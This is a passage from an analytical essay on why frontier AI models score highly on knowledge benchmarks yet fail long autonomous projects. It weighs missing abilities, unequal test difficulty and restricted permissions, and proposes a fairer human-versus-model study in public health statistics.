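However, the result for agentic capabilities is based on very little human evidence. The lab names three benchmarks as defining this ability, the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and GBAEval, but lists no human scores for any of them. It had to infer people's ability from other tests and from assumptions, for example that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Only 6% of the possible pairings of a test-taker with a benchmark had a score. In four of the lab's ten runs of the calculation, the estimates of people's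 agentic capabilities were so much lower that models would soon overtake even committees of experts. The lower and higher estimates fit the data equally well.

The scientific scale puts every model since 2023 above the human experts, although GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023 and the experts scored 70%. This may be because the experts scored low on other tests, such as 43% on a set of chemistry questions. In *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, which covers an earlier version with a single scale, the lab warned that reaching expert level meant only matching experts' accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks.

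### Are abilities missing?

Although knowledge and autonomy have no common scale, the same models did very well on questions and very badly on projects. The most natural explanation is that they lacked abilities the projects require. For an assessment dated September 2025, UK AISI interviewed experts inside and outside the institute about what was stopping AI from automating most cognitive work. It also reviewed the literature and held a workshop. Most of the experts it chose believe that further scaling of language models may be enough to produce AGI, so they probably gave less weight to fundamental obstacles than a wider group would.

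One reported weakness of AI systems is work that is hard to verify. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and coding because a program can check the answer. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to say which decision was responsible. The best counterevidence comes from GDPval, where professionals preferred GPT-5.2's reports and spreadsheets to their peers' more often than not. But those graders judged each product within about an hour, so they could not see whether a strategy that reads well would work in practice.

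The experts also thought that people had the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours. AISI extrapolated METR's earlier trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, to month-long tasks by 2030. That projection now looks cautious for software. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon of February 2026. If the trend continues beyond the lengths METR can measure, models would reach a month in spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in early 2027 at METR's estimated rate since 2024. Outside software, task length may not explain people's advantage, since success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer.

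Messy surroundings are a better candidate. Employees have to deal with interruptions, unclear priorities and other people, and agents did this badly in trials such as Project Vend. But some of those failures were probably due to the scaffold rather than the model, and agents improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its cleaner ones.

AISI's list also includes unreliability. Small errors can make a whole project fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). But real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, and METR's skilled participants were often unreliable too.

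The evidence is strongest that models have difficulty learning on the job. Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories fits this. So does the finding that METR's own maintainers repaired their software 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders, since a model starts every job as an outsider. Keeping notes or reading a company's whole archive clearly helps, but only if the agent consults the record at the right moment. The shop manager Luna still forgot its own attendance policy in August 2026.

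Most of the experts agreed that systems had not produced original insights of scientific value. OpenAI says its models have, in some cases, contributed new insights that experts then tested, though this is a developer's account of its own products. More importantly for the claim about autonomy, few jobs require original science. The human experts in *TasteVal* submitted nothing with a component new to the literature either, and they still beat the models of 2025.

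### Are the tests unequally hard?

A gap between two scores could also arise because one test is harder for reasons unrelated to autonomy, such as which tasks its makers chose to keep. GPQA's makers looked for questions that require specialist training, which favours a system trained on vast amounts of text. Mazeika and colleagues excluded writing projects, which suit AI systems better, from the Remote Labor Index.

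This choice could have a large effect on the score. If half of the index had consisted of written work on which GPT-5.2 did as well as on GDPval, its automation rate would have been about 37%, halfway between 2.5% and 71%. The true figure would be lower because GDPval doesn't measure whether a client would accept the product, but probably still well above 2.5%.

Frontier models have done worse than people on some short puzzles and better than professionals on some long tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of short visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule. According to Margondai and colleagues, people solved the puzzles in 62% of 13,405 attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, while frontier systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Solving puzzles this short doesn't require autonomy. Within months, GPT-5.2 was doing better than professionals on office tasks that take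 seven hours. For these two tests, familiarity with the kind of task explains the results better than the task's length or the autonomy it requires.

However, differences between tests can't explain why results reverse within a single test. On RE-Bench, agents beat experts when both had two hours and lost to them when both had 32, although the problems and the scoring stayed the same. In *TasteVal*, people and models used the same coding agent, and the best expert needed far less computing time than the models of 2024 and 2025. These two comparisons are better evidence of a real shortage of autonomous capability than the much larger gap between GPQA and the Remote Labor Index.

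### Are people withholding permission?

A third view is that the systems could already work alone but people don't let them. This may explain some of the small, closely supervised tasks in companies' usage records. Zheng and colleagues describe a data-engineering agent at ExxonMobil that the company rated highly for capability but deliberately held to a lower level of permission.

Such a decision can be sensible even if the agent rarely fails. Zheng and colleagues point out that a company can undo an agent's changes to stored code but not its commands to a chemical plant. The same agent could therefore be highly autonomous in one job and need approval for every action in the other, for reasons unrelated to its ability.

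But restricted permissions can't explain the test results. In the Remote Labor Index and METR's timed tasks, nobody had to approve the agents' actions, and the agents of 2025 still failed most of the freelance projects and most of the longest software tasks. The builders Pan and colleagues interviewed also restricted their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable.

Permission may affect ability indirectly. A company that denies an agent access to its files keeps it from learning how the company works, and may then conclude that the agent doesn't understand the business. Testers could check this by giving the same agent more access in stages without changing which actions it is allowed to take. If its proposals improved greatly, lack of access would have been part of the problem.

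### How to make a fair comparison

A better study would stay within one field, so that differences between biology and animation couldn't affect the result. Public health statistics would be suitable, because nearly all the work is done on a computer and there are plenty of experts. The tasks would range from a question to a project:

| Task | Typical time for an expert | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 minutes | Choose the right statistical test for a described set of data |
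| Problem | 1 hour | Find out why two tables of hospital admissions disagree |
| Assignment | 1 day | Clean the data and carry out an analysis somebody else has planned |
| Project | 2 weeks | Tell a health department whether its screening programme works |

In the project, the participant would also have to decide what data to request and what "works" means. OpenAI says that scientists who use its models still rely on their own judgement to frame problems and validate results, so a test of autonomy should include both tasks.

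The questions should cover the decisions that arise in the longer tasks, so that testers could estimate how much missing knowledge contributes to failure. Suppose a task depends on ten decisions, and a system gets 90% of them right when they appear as separate questions. If its errors were independent and it never corrected any, it should complete about 35% of such tasks (0.9¹⁰). If it completed only 10%, something besides missing knowledge would be responsible for the difference, such as failing to notice that a decision was needed.

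An expert might instead complete more projects than her answers to the separate questions would predict. If she got 80% of those questions right, the same calculation would predict success on about 11% of projects. If she completed half of them, she must have been catching her own mistakes or finding help in the material. In this invented example, the system knows more than the expert but is less able to work alone, and both conclusions are based on the same ten decisions.

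The same experts should attempt every type of task, and none of them should have written any of the tasks. Judges should mark the experts' and the systems' work together, without knowing whose it is, and fail any human work that isn't good enough. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) offers a checklist for designing and reporting such comparisons, and uses it to identify shortcomings in 115 existing ones.

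Equal time is hard to arrange, since an agent may finish in 20 minutes and gain nothing from the rest of the two weeks. Testers could publish results after two hours, a day and two weeks, and also for equal spending. Both sides should have the same files, programs and internet access, and the same client, who would answer questions from prepared notes. The testers would record every question, correction and rescue, and would run some projects with no help.

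Finally, each system and several experts would need to make many attempts. A study needs about 96 independent tasks to measure a success rate near 50% to within ten points either way. An expert's run cost $9,123 in *TasteVal*, and at that rate one human attempt at each task would cost about $876,000, not counting judges or a second expert. Cost is probably the main reason nobody has published a study like this.

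Existing studies have parts of the design. *TasteVal* comes closest to equal conditions, but it has only one type of task and no matching questions. RE-Bench varies the time limit. OpenAI's FrontierScience has both short problems and research problems in the same sciences, but no human scores for either. OpenAI could start by asking the 45 scientists who wrote the research problems to solve one another's.
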